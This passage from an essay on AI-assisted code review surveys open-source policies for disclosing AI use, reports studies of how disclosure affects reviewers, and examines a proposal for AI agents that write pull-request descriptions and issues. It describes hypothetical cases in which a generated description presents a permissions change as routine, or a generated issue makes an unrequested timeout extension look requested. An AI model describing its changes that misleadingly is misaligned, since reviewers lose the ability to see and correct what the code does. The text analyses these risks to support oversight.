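Disclosure rules require contributors to say when AI helped write a change, so that reviewers can decide how closely to read it. Hora and colleagues found that 48.8% of the policies they studied require disclosure and 4.6% explicitly do not require it. Only 14.9% forbid AI in code contributions.

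Projects disagree about what contributors should disclose about their AI use and where. Most policies that specify a place name the PR description, and some name the commit message. RustPython, a version of Python written in Rust, asks contributors to state in both places which tool they used and how much they used it. The Python library Requests tells contributors to remove tags that credit an AI as co-author and to take ownership of every line. *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop (2026)* found that many policies use vague terms, for example requiring disclosure only when a "significant" part of the code is AI-generated.

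These disclosures mostly concern the code. Reviewers would also benefit from knowing whether a human wrote or checked the description. Some policies address the text. Apache Flink, a data-processing system, warns that it will close requests with "walls of unreviewed prose" or padded commit messages. In all, 27.8% of the policies forbid AI in communication such as comments and discussions. But a rule against bad writing won't stop a short, clear description that leaves out the timeout. Requiring a human to write the description would help only if that person read the diff first.

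The best test so far gives little reason to think that disclosing AI use makes reviewers more careful. In the Microsoft experiment, disclosing it in the commit message had no detectable effect on ratings or the number of comments. Butler and colleagues suggest that this is because AI use was normal there: 97.8% of the engineers used it to write code. They cite a study at a Chinese technology company, where reviewers rated engineers who used AI as 9% less competent. The penalty came from reviewers who hadn't adopted AI themselves. A lower rating of the author doesn't show that reviewers read the code more closely, and neither result shows whether disclosure helps them find defects.

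Disclosure would be more useful if it included evidence that reviewers could check. Plate, a toolkit for building text editors, has a policy of asking contributors to include their prompts or session logs if possible. A reviewer who had the prompt could see, for example, that the user had asked only for a rename.

### The case for generating more of the text

*Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* proposes automating much more of the process. When a developer starts a pull request, one AI agent would write the title and description from the diff, and another would link the request to an issue. The developer would have to check the text and the link before submitting. Other agents would then run the code, estimate the risk, and compare the change with the issue. A final agent would write a summary for the reviewer, with evidence for each claim and a warning wherever confidence is low.

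This proposal includes several of the safeguards described above, but its designers haven't tested the whole system. If the issue asked only for a rename, the comparison should classify the new timeout as an unrelated change and highlight the line. The system could also help with human-written requests that would otherwise have no description.

The designers give the example of the first agent describing a change to access permissions as routine business logic. The system might then assign a general programmer to review it instead of a security expert, and the reviewer could miss a serious flaw. The designers rely on the developer to correct the description before this happens, but they warn that automation bias may lead developers to accept a detailed, authoritative-looking description without checking it properly.

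When no suitable issue exists, the proposed system would write one from the diff, the commit messages and the generated description. For the session-timeout change, it might create an issue called "Rename session check and extend timeout". The change would then match the issue perfectly, although nobody had asked for a longer timeout. The developer is also supposed to check the generated issue, but may have no other record of the request to compare it with. Keeping the user's original words would avoid this problem and take almost no effort.
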